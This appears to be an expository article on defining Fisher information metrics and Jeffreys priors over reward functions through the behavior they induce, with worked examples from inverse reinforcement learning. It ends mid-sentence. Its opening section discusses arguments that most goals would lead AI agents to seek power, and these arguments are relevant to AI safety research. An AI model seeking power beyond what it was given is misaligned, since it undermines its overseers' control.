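# Fisher information metrics on reward functions, defined by the behavior they produce

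## Rewards, behavior and the search for a neutral prior over goals

A reward function assigns a number to every action an agent can take in every situation it can meet. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, use reward functions to state goals formally, with the agent aiming to collect as much reward as possible over time. The Fisher information metric, which comes from statistics, measures how far apart two probability distributions are by how easily they can be told apart from data. When an agent chooses partly at random, its reward function determines a probability distribution over actions, so the metric can also measure how far apart two goals are, judged by the behavior they produce. The metric also defines volume, which can serve as a prior, meaning a probability distribution over possible goals that is chosen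 before seeing any behavior.

### Shares of an infinite set

Several arguments about advanced AI have the form "most goals lead to X". The best known concerns power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2012 that certain intermediate aims would help an agent "for a wide range of final goals", so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Later writers added power to the list. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that the leading defenses of this idea can support predictions of catastrophe, partly because an agent may find power useful without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it. Both supporters and critics have to say what "most" means. If infinitely many goals favor seeking power and infinitely many do not, counting cannot determine what share favors it. That requires a measure, a rule that gives each set of goals a weight. Tarsney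 (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, restates "most final goals make it rational to pursue g" as a claim about an agent with a randomly generated utility function, so he has to specify the random process. Some critics reject this whole style of reasoning. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* traces it to a misuse of the principle of indifference, the rule of giving every possibility equal probability.

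### Why "uniform" is not enough

A uniform distribution, the obvious choice for a neutral prior, gives different probabilities depending on how the unknown quantity is parameterized. Let p be the probability that a coin lands heads, and suppose we know only that p lies between 0 and 1. A uniform prior on p gives a 50% probability that p exceeds 1/2. Someone else might describe the same coin by q = p², the probability of two heads in a row, and put a uniform prior on q. Since p exceeds 1/2 exactly when q exceeds 1/4, the probability is now 75%, even though both people claim the same ignorance about the coin. *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (Kass and Wasserman, 1996) describes this as the failure of uniform priors to be invariant under a change of parameters. Avoiding it requires some way to pick out a privileged parameterization.

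A uniform prior over rewards also depends on the choice of parameter, and the effect can be much larger. Suppose an agent chooses between a right option with reward 1 and a left option with reward w, somewhere between 0.01 and 100. A uniform prior on w gives a 99% probability that the agent prefers left. If we instead describe the same rewards by v = 1/w, which has the same range, a uniform prior on v gives 1%. A uniform prior on log w gives 50%, and no fact about the agent favors one of these parameters over the others.

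Tarsney avoids this trap by requiring that any assignment of utilities to outcomes be exactly as likely as the same utilities assigned in a different order. Left and right are then equally likely to be best. But this symmetry gives a definite answer only after someone has listed the outcomes. If the list splits "left" into two outcomes, left by day and left by night, the best outcome lies on the left with probability 2/3 (ignoring ties). Kass and Wasserman illustrate the same difficulty with a question about the star Sirius. Indifference puts the probability of life there at 1/2 if the alternatives are "life" and "no life", but at 1/3 if they are "life", "planets but no life" and "no planets". They treat this partitioning paradox as the finite version of the problem with parameters. The essay *counting arguments in ai safety* draws a similar lesson from the random chords of a circle, since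 there is no single correct way to draw a chord at random.

### From rewards to policies

The escape route examined here runs through behavior, so it needs a precise account of how a reward function produces behavior. The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). As Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it, an MDP consists of

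- a set of states and a set of actions;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after an action;
- a distribution over starting states;
- a reward function R;
- a discount rate γ, which makes later rewards count for less.

The reward may depend on the current state, the action and the next state. As long as the transition function stays the same, averaging over the next state gives R(s, a), a single number for each state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. A trajectory is one complete run of states and actions.

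The agent with two options is the smallest interesting case: one state, two actions, and then the run ends. Write Δ for the reward of left minus the reward of right. A perfectly rational agent goes left whenever Δ is positive, however small, so its behavior depends only on the sign of Δ and stays the same as Δ grows from 0.001 to 1,000. Most work on real behavior therefore assumes some noise. The temperature α sets its amount, and the probability of an action is proportional to exp(value/α). Here that gives

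p(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/α)).

The agent goes left about 73% of the time when the gap equals α and about 95% of the time when it equals 3α. As α approaches zero, the agent becomes perfectly rational, and as α grows, its choices approach a fair coin toss.

With more than one step, "value" can mean two things. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and choosing perfectly ever after. A Boltzmann-rational policy picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q*/α), as if the agent were noisy now but expected to be flawless later. A soft-optimal policy instead maximizes expected reward plus α times the entropy of its own choices, where entropy is a measure of how random they are. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give its form as

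π(a | s) = exp((Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s))/α),

where V_soft(s) is the best attainable sum of future reward and entropy bonus from state s, and Q_soft(s, a) is the same sum after the agent commits to action a. (They write β for α. Skalse and Abate use β in the Boltzmann-rational formula for the inverse of α.)

The two policies coincide in the one-step example, but with a second step the same reward function can produce different behavior under the two models of rationality. Suppose left leads to a second junction with two exits, right leads to a corridor with one, and every reward is zero with no discounting. Both options then have Q* = 0, so the Boltzmann-rational agent goes each way half the time. For the soft-optimal agent, the second junction adds an entropy bonus of α log 2, which doubles the weight on left, so the agent goes left with probability 2/3.

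The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average action in that state. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behavior.

### Fisher information and Jeffreys' rule

Take any family of probability distributions p(x | θ), where x is the data and θ = (θ₁, …, θ_d) are the parameters. The Fisher information matrix has entries

I_ij(θ) = E[ ∂ log p(x | θ)/∂θ_i · ∂ log p(x | θ)/∂θ_j ],

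with the average taken over data drawn from p(x | θ) itself. An entry on the diagonal is large when a small change in that parameter alters the probabilities of the data a great deal. The matrix also gives the local form of the usual distances between distributions. For a small change δ in the parameters, the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the old distribution and the new one is approximately ½ δᵀI(θ)δ. This makes I(θ) a metric: it assigns the step δ the length √(δᵀI(θ)δ).

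In 1946 the geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed, as a general rule, making the prior density proportional to √det I(θ), where I(θ) is the Fisher information matrix. This is now called the Jeffreys prior. Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2009), in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*, point out that he arrived at the matrix by approximating distances between distributions, and that such distances do not depend on how the distributions are parameterized.

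The invariance takes a few lines to prove. Let φ be a second set of parameters, with θ a smooth, invertible function of φ, and let J be the matrix of derivatives ∂θ_i/∂φ_j. By the chain rule, the gradient of log p with respect to φ is Jᵀ times the gradient with respect to θ. Substituting this into the definition gives

I(φ) = Jᵀ I(θ) J.

The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, so det I(φ) = det I(θ) · (det J)², and therefore

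√det I(φ) = √det I(θ) · |det J|.

Switching from θ to φ changes any probability density by the same factor, |det J|, so two people who apply the rule in different parameters assign the same probability to every set of distributions.

For one toss of the coin, the derivative of the log-likelihood is 1/p after heads, which has probability p, and −1/(1 − p) after tails, which has probability 1 − p. The expected square is 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1/(p(1 − p)), so the Jeffreys density is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). This integrates to π, so the normalized prior is 1/(π√(p(1 − p))), the arcsine law. Starting from q = p² leads to the same distribution, so p exceeds 1/2 with probability 50% either way. The prior is far from flat in p, with about 20% of its mass below p = 0.1, another 20% above 0.9, and only 6% between 0.45 and 0.55. For a die with k faces, the density is proportional to 1/√(p₁p₂⋯p_k),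 which is the Dirichlet distribution with every parameter equal to 1/2.

Both of these priors are proper, meaning their total mass is finite and can be scaled to one. The rule does not guarantee this. For the mean of a normal distribution with known variance, it gives a constant density over the whole real line, which has infinite mass.

### What the prior measures

The Jeffreys prior puts extra mass near 0 and 1 because a small difference in p is much easier to detect there than in the middle of the scale. After n tosses, the standard error in estimating p is √(p(1 − p)/n). Reducing it to 0.01 takes 2,500 tosses if p is 0.5, but only about 100 if p is 0.01. The Jeffreys density at 0.01 is about five times the density at 0.5, which is the square root of the ratio between those numbers of tosses.

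Balasubramanian (2008), in *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics*, uses this to derive the prior. He fixes a sample size N and defines a region around each distribution in the family, containing the distributions that cannot be reliably distinguished from it with N observations. To leading order, each region is an ellipsoid whose volume is a constant times N^(−d/2)/√det I(θ). He then covers the parameter space with such regions, with little overlap, and gives each the same weight. More regions fit where they are smaller, so the density of weight is proportional to √det I(θ). The sample size and the tolerated error rates cancel when the weights are normalized, leaving the Jeffreys prior, which is uniform over distinguishable distributions rather than parameter values.

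The proof above used only the rule I(φ) = JᵀI(θ)J, which holds for every Riemannian metric (a smoothly varying inner product on small steps), so invariance alone does not single out this prior. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) keeps this point separate from the question of what makes the Fisher metric special. The mathematician Nikolai Chentsov answered that question with a theorem about sufficient statistics. A sufficient statistic is a summary of the data that keeps everything relevant to the parameters. If someone tosses a coin ten times, the number of heads is sufficient for p, because once the number is known, every order of heads and tails is equally likely, whatever p is. Summarizing data can never raise the Fisher information, as *Information Geometry for the Working Information Theorist* (2023) explains, and a sufficient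 summary leaves it unchanged. Dowty (2017), *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families*, gives a version of the theorem for finite sets of outcomes, in which the Fisher metric is the only one, up to a constant factor, that is defined on all such models and invariant under all sufficient statistics. The constant disappears when one normalizes the prior.

A small example shows the idea of the proof. At the uniform distribution over three outcomes, relabeling the outcomes must not change any length, so the metric must be a multiple of the ordinary sum of squares. A coin with probabilities (1/3, 2/3) can be reduced to this case by tossing a separate fair coin whenever the second side comes up and recording the result. The record then has three equally likely outcomes. The fair coin's probabilities don't depend on the first coin's bias, so adding the toss must not change lengths. A small step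 (u, −u) in the original probabilities becomes (u, −u/2, −u/2), whose sum of squares is 3u²/2. Multiplying by 3, the value of 1/p at each of the three outcomes, gives 9u²/2, which matches the Fisher formula at (1/3, 2/3), 3u² + 3u²/2. Similar splits prove the result for every distribution with rational probabilities, and continuity extends it to the rest.

Dowty notes that later extensions of the theorem to infinite sets of outcomes need further assumptions and do not rule out another natural metric on one particular model considered by itself. His own version closes part of this gap for exponential families, a broad class that includes the coin, the die and the normal distribution. The theorem also does not imply that volume should be used as a prior. People who use it that way are choosing to give equally distinguishable regions equal weight, and Jeffreys himself did not always do this.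 Robert and colleagues describe an exception he made for problems with m groups of normally distributed measurements, where each group has its own unknown mean and all share one unknown variance. With only two measurements per group and many groups, his general rule leads to an estimate of about half the true variance. Difficulties of this kind later led José Bernardo to develop reference priors. Kass and Wasserman add that Jeffreys came to regard the choice of prior as a convention, like the choice of units of measurement, and did not claim that logic singles out one correct description of ignorance.

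### Reward parameters as parameters of a family of policies

The proposal is to treat the parameters of a reward function like the bias of a coin, as parameters of a probability distribution over what is observed. For a given environment, temperature and model of rationality, each parameter vector θ defines a reward function, which defines a policy, and the policy and environment together define a probability distribution over trajectories. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this is well defined for soft-optimal agents, because at any positive temperature each reward function has exactly one soft-optimal policy, whose values vary smoothly with the reward. The trajectory distributions therefore form a statistical family indexed by θ, with a Fisher information matrix and, where Jeffreys' rule applies, a Jeffreys prior. No one appears to have published such a prior over reward functions,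 although the results needed to construct it have all been published.

An agent with two options behaves like a coin toss with p = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/α)), where Δ is the reward gap between the options. Because the prior is invariant under reparameterization, the prior on Δ is the coin's arcsine law for p, rewritten in terms of Δ. It is proper and symmetric around zero. About 41% of its mass is on gaps larger than 2.2α in either direction, where the agent favors one option by more than nine to one. A modeler who starts from w = 1 + Δ, or from any other smooth relabeling of the gap, gets the same distribution over agents.

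Jeffreys' rule gives the same prior whatever coordinates are used for a model, but the prior still depends on the choice of model. Splitting "left" into two actions turns the coin into a three-sided die and raises the prior probability that the favorite action lies on the left from 1/2 to 2/3, as it did under Tarsney's symmetry condition. The rule also requires a Fisher matrix with a nonzero determinant. If the agent is described by its two rewards instead of the gap between them, adding the same amount to both doesn't change its behavior, so the determinant is zero at every point and the formula for the prior gives zero everywhere.

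## How behavior defines a distance between reward functions

### One choice between two actions

The agent with two options already shows how the metric works. It goes left with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/α)), where Δ is the reward gap and α the temperature. If the agent goes left, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to Δ is (1 − p)/α, and if it goes right, −p/α. The average of the squares is

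I(Δ) = p(1 − p)/α² = 1/(4α² cosh²(Δ/2α)).

The distance between two reward gaps is the integral of √I(Δ) between them. The distance from a gap of zero to a gap of α is about 0.48. The distance from a gap of 10α to infinity is only 0.013, because an agent with a gap of 10α already goes left more than 99.99% of the time, so its behavior can barely change as the gap grows. The full line of gaps, from minus infinity to plus infinity, has length π.

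This finite length is why the Jeffreys prior on Δ is proper. Its density is

1/(2πα cosh(Δ/2α)),

and the prior probability of a gap below Δ is (2/π) arctan(exp(Δ/2α)), or (2/π) arcsin √p in terms of p. Half of the mass lies on agents that choose their favorite option more than 85% of the time, 13% on agents above 99% and 4% on agents above 99.9%.

Statisticians have long used this distribution for other purposes. It is the log-F distribution with both parameters equal to 1, and *Bias in Odds Ratios From Logistic Regression Methods With Sparse Data Sets* describes the log-F family as priors on log-odds. If the two options differ in several respects, the model becomes a logistic regression, with the differences as predictors and the reward weights, divided by α, as coefficients. *Progression to the mean* (2026) notes that the Jeffreys prior on these coefficients is again proper for binary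 outcomes.

Descriptions of this prior can seem to conflict because its density peaks in different places on the reward and probability scales. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, prove that if no predictor is redundant, the determinant of the information matrix is largest when every coefficient is zero and vanishes as coefficients go to infinity. On the reward scale, the density therefore peaks at complete indifference. On the probability scale, it peaks at 0 and 1, and *A comment on priors for Bayesian occupancy models* objects that the prior is informative because it puts high probability near those values. *Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors* (2021) uses the same distribution to warn against drawing conclusions from the two peaks in a plot of its density. The posterior's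 peak also depends on the scale. After one observed choice of left, the posterior density peaks at p = 3/4 on the reward scale and at p = 1 on the probability scale.

The prior's tails matter when an agent always makes the same choice. Kosmidis and Firth give an example from basketball, using a model in which p above is the probability that one team beats another and Δ is the difference in their abilities. By 3 December 2014 the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games that season, so the maximum likelihood estimate of their ability was minus infinity. Multiplying the likelihood by the Jeffreys density made the estimate finite. Similarly, if an agent goes left 17 times out of 17, maximum likelihood gives an infinite reward gap. With the Jeffreys prior, the posterior density of the gap peaks at α log 35, or about 3.6α.

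### Several choices in a row

When an agent makes a series of choices, each action also affects the choices it will face later. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour work out the Fisher matrix for this case, in order to study how quickly inverse reinforcement learning can succeed. Their rewards are linear in a list of features:

r(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s, a).

For a delivery robot, the features might be the time, the energy and the number of parcels delivered at each step, and the parameters θ say how much each one counts. For a run of T steps, the soft-optimal policy follows from three equations, which one solves backwards from the last step with V = 0 after the end:

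Q_t(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V_{t+1}(s′)]

V_t(s) = α log Σ_a exp(Q_t(s, a)/α)

π_t(a | s) = exp((Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s))/α)

Here s′ is the next state, and Q and V include the entropy bonus. The first two are the soft Bellman equations. Differentiating them with respect to one weight θ_i gives

∂Q_t(s, a)/∂θ_i = φ_i(s, a) + E[∂V_{t+1}(s′)/∂θ_i]

∂V_t(s)/∂θ_i = Σ_a π_t(a | s) ∂Q_t(s, a)/∂θ_i.

These are the equations for an ordinary expected total. The derivative of Q_t(s, a) is the expected amount of feature i that the agent collects from that point on if it takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. The derivative of V_t(s) is the same amount averaged over the actions. The entropy bonus has dropped out. The effect of θ on the policy has also dropped out, because the policy is already optimal and small changes to it have no first-order effect on the value.

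The difference between the two derivatives is the feature advantage,

A_{t,i}(s, a) = ∂Q_t(s, a)/∂θ_i − ∂V_t(s)/∂θ_i,

which is how much more of feature i the agent can expect after action a than after its average action in that state. From the third equation,

∂ log π_t(a | s)/∂θ_i = A_{t,i}(s, a)/α.

The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its starting state, its transitions and its actions. Only the action probabilities depend on θ, so the trajectory's score (the gradient of its log-probability) is the sum of the feature advantages along the trajectory, divided by α.

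The Fisher matrix is the average of the score times its own transpose. Multiplying out the sum produces terms that pair an earlier step with a later one, and these average to zero: whatever has happened before, the advantages in the current state average to zero over the agent's next action. What remains is

I(θ) = (1/α²) Σ_t E[A_t A_tᵀ],

where A_t is the vector of feature advantages at step t and the average is over the agent's own trajectories. A state contributes in proportion to how often the agent visits it, and only if its actions lead to different amounts of some feature. If some combination of weights has no effect on behavior, the matrix gives it length zero.

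A convenient test case is an agent that chooses between a junction on the left with two exits and a corridor with one. Let θ₁ be the reward for going left and θ₂ the reward for taking the first exit at the junction, with all other rewards zero. At θ₁ = θ₂ = 0, the soft-optimal agent goes left with probability 2/3 and then takes each exit with equal probability.

- For the first feature, the advantage of going left is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 and that of going right is −2/3. The average square is 2/9. The choice of exit has no effect on this feature.
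- For the second feature, going left brings an expected 1/2 and going right brings 0, so the advantages are 1/6 and −1/3, with an average square of 1/18. At the junction, which the agent reaches 2/3 of the time, the advantages are 1/2 and −1/2. This adds 1/6, for a total of 2/9.
- The product of the two advantages at the first step averages 1/9.

The diagonal entries of α²I are both 2/9, and the off-diagonal entries are both 1/9. The choice at the start provides a quarter of the information about θ₂, even though θ₂ is a reward for something that happens later, so an observer who watched only the exits would miss that quarter.

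A Boltzmann-rational agent has a different matrix from a soft-optimal one. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give its score, which has the same form except that the expected features come from perfect play after the current action instead of the agent's own policy. They note that the derivatives exist only almost everywhere, because the perfect policy jumps when two actions tie. In the junction example, this happens at θ₂ = 0. Just above zero, perfect play takes the first exit, so going left brings one unit of the second feature. Just below zero, going left brings none. At θ₁ = 0, the information about θ₂ jumps from 1/8 to 3/8 (in units of 1/α²) as θ₂ crosses zero, whereas for the soft-optimal agent it changes smoothly.

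### The metric in units of reward

The Fisher matrix says how well an observer can tell two reward functions apart. For soft-optimal agents it also says how costly it is to confuse them. Let J*(θ) be the optimal value, meaning the best attainable sum of expected reward and entropy bonus over a whole run. Its first derivatives are the expected feature totals. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, is α times the Fisher matrix:

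∇²J*(θ) = αI(θ).

For the single choice, with the reward for going right set to zero, the optimal value is α log(1 + exp(Δ/α)). Its slope is p and its curvature is p(1 − p)/α, which equals αI(Δ). The identity also gives the agent's response to a change in its goal. In the junction example, increasing θ₁ by a small amount ε raises the expected number of left turns by (2/9)ε/α and the expected number of first exits by (1/9)ε/α.

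A second identity holds for reward functions that are far apart. Write J(θ, π′) for the expected reward plus entropy bonus that some other policy π′ collects when θ is the true goal. Rearranging the first and third equations above gives

r(s, a) = α log π_t(a | s) + V_t(s) − E[V_{t+1}(s′)].

When we add this up along a run of π′, the values cancel in pairs until only the starting value is left. The remaining terms compare the log-probabilities of the two policies, and the result is

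J*(θ) − J(θ, π′) = α KL(P′ ‖ P_θ),

where P′ and P_θ are the trajectory distributions of π′ and of the soft-optimal policy for θ, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The value that an agent loses by following the wrong policy is α times a statistical distance.

Suppose the true rewards for left and right differ by 2α, but an agent treats them as equal and chooses by tossing a fair coin. The best attainable value is 2.13α and the agent gets 1.69α, so it loses 0.43α. If the rewards are in fact equal and the agent acts as if they differed by 2α, it loses 0.33α of entropy bonus. The two losses differ because KL divergence is not symmetric. As the two reward functions approach each other, both losses approach (α/2)δᵀI(θ)δ, where δ is the difference in their weights.

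Two goals are therefore close in this metric when an agent pursuing one of them does nearly as well by the standard of the other. This meaning holds even if no one observes the agent. But the standard includes the entropy bonus, so it penalizes an agent for being too decisive even if the agent gains no less reward. The standard also covers only the environment in question, so two goals that match on every delivery route may differ on everything else.

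Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also bound how fast the metric can change as the reward function changes. Their bound uses B, an upper bound on the length of the summed feature advantages along any run. Changing the weights by a vector of length L multiplies the squared length of any small step, as measured by the metric, by a factor between exp(−BL/α) and exp(BL/α). The Jeffreys density with d weights therefore falls no faster than exp(−dBL/2α). For a single choice, B is 1, and the density 1/cosh(Δ/2α) falls at this rate for large gaps.

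### Chance events carry no information about goals

The Fisher matrix is easier to compute when every action has only one possible outcome. The probability of each trajectory is then proportional to exp(total reward/α), and the Fisher matrix is the covariance matrix of the feature totals, divided by α². In the junction example, the three possible trajectories are equally likely at θ = 0, and the covariances of their feature totals are 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9, as before.

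The shortcut gives the wrong answer when transitions are random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour split the covariance of the feature totals into two parts, one from the agent's choices and one from the environment's randomness. Only the first part belongs in the Fisher matrix, because the transition probabilities don't depend on the reward function.

Suppose that going left leads to a room with a prize half of the time and to an empty room otherwise, while going right always leads to an empty room. The prize is worth θ, and nothing else has any value. At θ = 0 the agent goes left or right with equal probability, so it wins the prize a quarter of the time, and the number of prizes has a variance of 3/16. Going left yields half a prize on average and going right yields none, so the feature advantages are 1/4 and −1/4. Their average square, 1/16, is the Fisher information. The other 2/16 of the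 variance comes from the randomness of where going left leads. Using the variance of the number of prizes as the Fisher information would therefore give three times the correct value.

The error grows with θ. An agent that values the prize very highly almost always goes left, so we learn almost nothing more about θ from its choices, and the Fisher information approaches zero. But the variance of the number of prizes approaches 1/4, because the agent still wins only half of the time. The density of a prior built on the wrong matrix would level off at a positive constant, giving it infinite mass, whereas the correct prior is proper. The wrong matrix also depends on how we write the reward. If we attach an average reward of θ/2 to going left, instead of θ to the room with the prize, the agent behaves exactly as before, but the variance of the feature total at θ = 0 drops from 3/16 to 1/16.

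The difference also affects learning. One common approach to inverse reinforcement learning chooses the reward weights that reproduce the demonstrator's average feature totals, which in this example means counting prizes, while maximum likelihood means counting left turns. Near θ = 0, counting prizes takes three times as many runs to reach the same accuracy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a limit on the accuracy of any estimator. When the number n of observed runs is large, every estimator has some reward function, in any chosen neighborhood, for which its error has squared Fisher length at least cd/n with probability at least 1/2, where c is a fixed constant. Matching feature totals comes within logarithmic factors of this limit when transitions are deterministic, but random transitions add variance that can keep it further away. Maximum likelihood avoids that variance, but its loss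 function is no longer convex, so an algorithm may get stuck at a poor solution. It is not known whether any method is both computationally efficient and statistically optimal when transitions are random.

### Tasks without an end

The formula for I(θ) adds up a contribution from every step, so for an agent that keeps choosing forever the sum can be infinite. Discounting solves this. Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard construction in which the run stops with probability 1 − γ after each step, where γ is the discount rate. The agent is still acting at step t with probability γ^(t−1), so an ordinary total over the run that stops at random has the same average as a discounted total over the endless run. Applied to reward weights, this gives

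I(θ) = (1/α²) Σ_t γ^(t−1) E[A_t A_tᵀ],

where the feature advantages now come from discounted totals.

For an agent that faces the same two options again and again, the Fisher information is p(1 − p)/(α²(1 − γ)). With γ = 0.99, a run lasts 100 steps on average and carries 100 times the information of a single choice. This factor is the same for every reward gap, so it cancels when we normalize the prior. In a larger environment it doesn't simply cancel, because γ also determines how much weight the sum gives to states that the agent reaches late in a run.

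An observer could also watch for a fixed number of steps, regardless of the agent's discount rate γ. This would give a valid Fisher matrix with different weights on the steps. But the link to the optimal value requires step t to have weight γ^(t−1).

### Where researchers already compute the matrix

Sevriukov and colleagues compute a Fisher matrix of this kind inside a learning algorithm with two nested loops. The inner loop trains a policy for the current reward function, and the outer loop adjusts the reward function so that the trained policy makes an expert's recorded actions more probable. Choosing the adjustment requires calculating how the trained policy would respond to a change in the reward function. This calculation involves the inverse of the Hessian of the inner loss, a matrix with one row and one column for each policy parameter. They show that at the optimum this Hessian is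 α times the discounted Fisher matrix, which they can estimate from sampled runs.

Their proof makes a stronger assumption than it needs, namely that the trained policy exactly matches a distribution in which each run's probability is proportional to the environment's own probabilities times exp(total reward/α). This almost never holds when runs stop at random. Suppose that every reward is zero and the agent has two actions at each step. That distribution gives longer runs extra weight because they contain more possible sequences of actions, but no policy can delay a random stop. The result still holds as long as the family of policies includes the soft-optimal one. By the discounted version of the KL identity above, the inner loss then exceeds its minimum by α times a KL divergence, and the Hessian of that divergence at the optimum is the Fisher matrix.

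The matrix they compute, F, measures distances between settings of the policy's parameters ω, which might be the weights of a neural network. A metric on reward functions requires one more step. Let C be the matrix of derivatives of the expected feature totals with respect to ω. A small change δ in the reward weights moves the optimal policy parameters by (1/α)F⁻¹Cδ, and measuring that movement with F gives

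I(θ) = (1/α²) CᵀF⁻¹C.

This is the change-of-parameters rule from the proof of invariance, except that the matrix of derivatives no longer has to be square. Sevriukov and colleagues derive sample-based formulas for all the quantities in it but do not need I(θ) itself, since their algorithm uses only the gradient for the outer loop. For the single choice, with ω the log-odds of going left, both F and C equal p(1 − p), and the formula gives p(1 − p)/α².

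The experiments tested the algorithm on CartPole, in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart, and on a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard control problem with continuous actions. One version of the algorithm stores the full Fisher matrix, and another stores a compressed sketch of it. The baseline was ML-IRL, an earlier method that alternates small policy and reward updates and never inverts a matrix. Each method had 24 hours to learn a reward function, which was then used to train a new policy.

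| | ML-IRL | Full Fisher matrix | Sketched Fisher matrix | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: true return of the new policy | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| CartPole: rank correlation of learned and true returns | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 | – |
| LQR: true return of the new policy | −25.4 | −36.8 | −28.6 | −23.2 |
| LQR: rank correlation of learned and true returns | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.97 | – |

On LQR, the Fisher-based versions ranked trajectories better, but their policies did somewhat worse. On CartPole, the methods differed little. The Fisher-based updates are also slow, with one outer update on LQR taking about 1,000 seconds, compared with 54 for ML-IRL. The experiments cover only two small tasks with a handful of runs, so they are better evidence that the matrix is usable in practice than that it improves learning.

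Two techniques that make the algorithm work would cause problems in a prior. The first is damping. The estimated matrix is hard to invert reliably, so Sevriukov and colleagues add a multiple λ of the identity matrix to it. In their tests, the final loss was about 185 with λ = 1, but 533 with λ = 0.001 and 699 with λ = 100. Adding the identity matrix amounts to adding ordinary straight-line distance in the policy's parameters, so the result again depends on the parameterization, which the Fisher metric was supposed to prevent.

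The second device is sketching. A sketch that tracked at most 64 directions reached a slightly lower loss than the full matrix and ran 17% faster. This kind of approximation can work well for a gradient step, where the directions with the most information dominate. But the Jeffreys density depends on the determinant, which is the product of all the eigenvalues, so a 50% error in the smallest eigenvalue changes the density as much as a 50% error in the largest.

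## Rewards that produce the same behavior

Jeffreys' rule fails when a change to the reward function doesn't affect the agent's behavior, such as adding the same amount to both rewards of the agent with two options. Such a change is called a null direction. All rewards that produce the same behavior in a given environment, under a given model of rationality, form an equivalence class. If every state and action can have any reward, null directions always exist, so a prior over goals must handle them.

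### Changes that leave behavior alone

Potential shaping moves reward from one step of a run to another. Choose any function v on the states, with v = 0 once the run has ended, and change the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + v(s) − γv(s′).

Many papers write −Φ for v. Suppose the agent chooses, without discounting, between going left to a junction with two exits and entering a corridor with one. Setting v = 1 at the junction and 0 elsewhere subtracts 1 from the reward for going left and adds 1 to the reward for taking either exit from the junction. Each route's total reward is unchanged, so a soft-optimal agent with no other rewards still goes left 2/3 of the time. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every MDP.

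Adding a constant to every reward is a special case if the run never ends. With γ = 0.9 and v = 10 everywhere, each reward rises by 10 − 9 = 1. But if the agent can end the run, adding a constant can change its behavior. If every step brings an extra 1, an agent that can stop now or walk ten more steps gains an extra 10, before discounting, by walking. Requiring v = 0 after the end rules this case out.

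When rewards depend on the next state as well as the current state and action, they can also be redistributed among the possible next states. This leaves behavior unchanged as long as the expected reward for each state and action stays the same. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next state. Suppose a shortcut is open half of the time. One reward function gives 4 if the agent finds it open and −2 if the agent finds it closed, while another gives 1 either way. Both average 1, so an agent that maximizes expected reward takes the shortcut equally often under either. The two are equivalent only at those odds. If the shortcut were closed three quarters of the time, the first reward function would average −0.5 and the second would still average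 1.

Rewards in places that the agent can never reach, such as a prize behind a permanently locked door, also have no effect on its behavior. A noisy agent sometimes picks options it dislikes, so only the environment can make a place unreachable for it. If one option is worse than the other by 10α, the agent still picks it about once in 22,000 choices, so an observer with enough data would learn about the rewards that follow. A perfectly rational agent would never pick that option, so the rewards that follow could vary widely without affecting its behavior, as long as they didn't become attractive enough to change its choice.

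The last degeneracy appears only when the temperature α is unknown. Choice probabilities depend on reward divided by α, so multiplying reward and temperature by the same positive number has no effect. A reward gap of 2 at temperature 1 and a gap of 4 at temperature 2 both produce an agent that chooses the better option 88% of the time. If the temperature is known, we can infer the scale of the reward function from behavior. At temperature 1, for example, doubling the gap from 2 to 4 raises the probability of choosing the better option from 88% to 98%.

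### What a policy determines

Skalse and colleagues prove that this catalog is complete for the two standard kinds of noisy agent. They assume a finite MDP with exponential discounting and a known temperature, and they ask what would remain uncertain after an unlimited amount of data. Their results include these cases:

| What the observer knows exactly | Changes to the reward function that remain possible |
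|---|---|
| The agent's Q-function | Redistribution |
| A Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal policy | Redistribution and shaping |
| The distribution of trajectories from such a policy | Redistribution, shaping and any change to unreachable transitions |
| A perfectly rational policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |

Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal agents have the same equivalence classes, even though they respond differently to the same rewards. The last row allows a much wider range of rewards than the others. A noisy agent makes a mistake more often when the mistake loses little reward, so the frequency of its mistakes gives information about the sizes of reward differences, which a flawless agent would not reveal.

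Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the same classes from the other direction, starting with a policy and constructing every reward function that fits it. Their agent is soft-optimal, with rewards that depend on the state and the action. For any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v on the states, exactly one reward function has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its value function:

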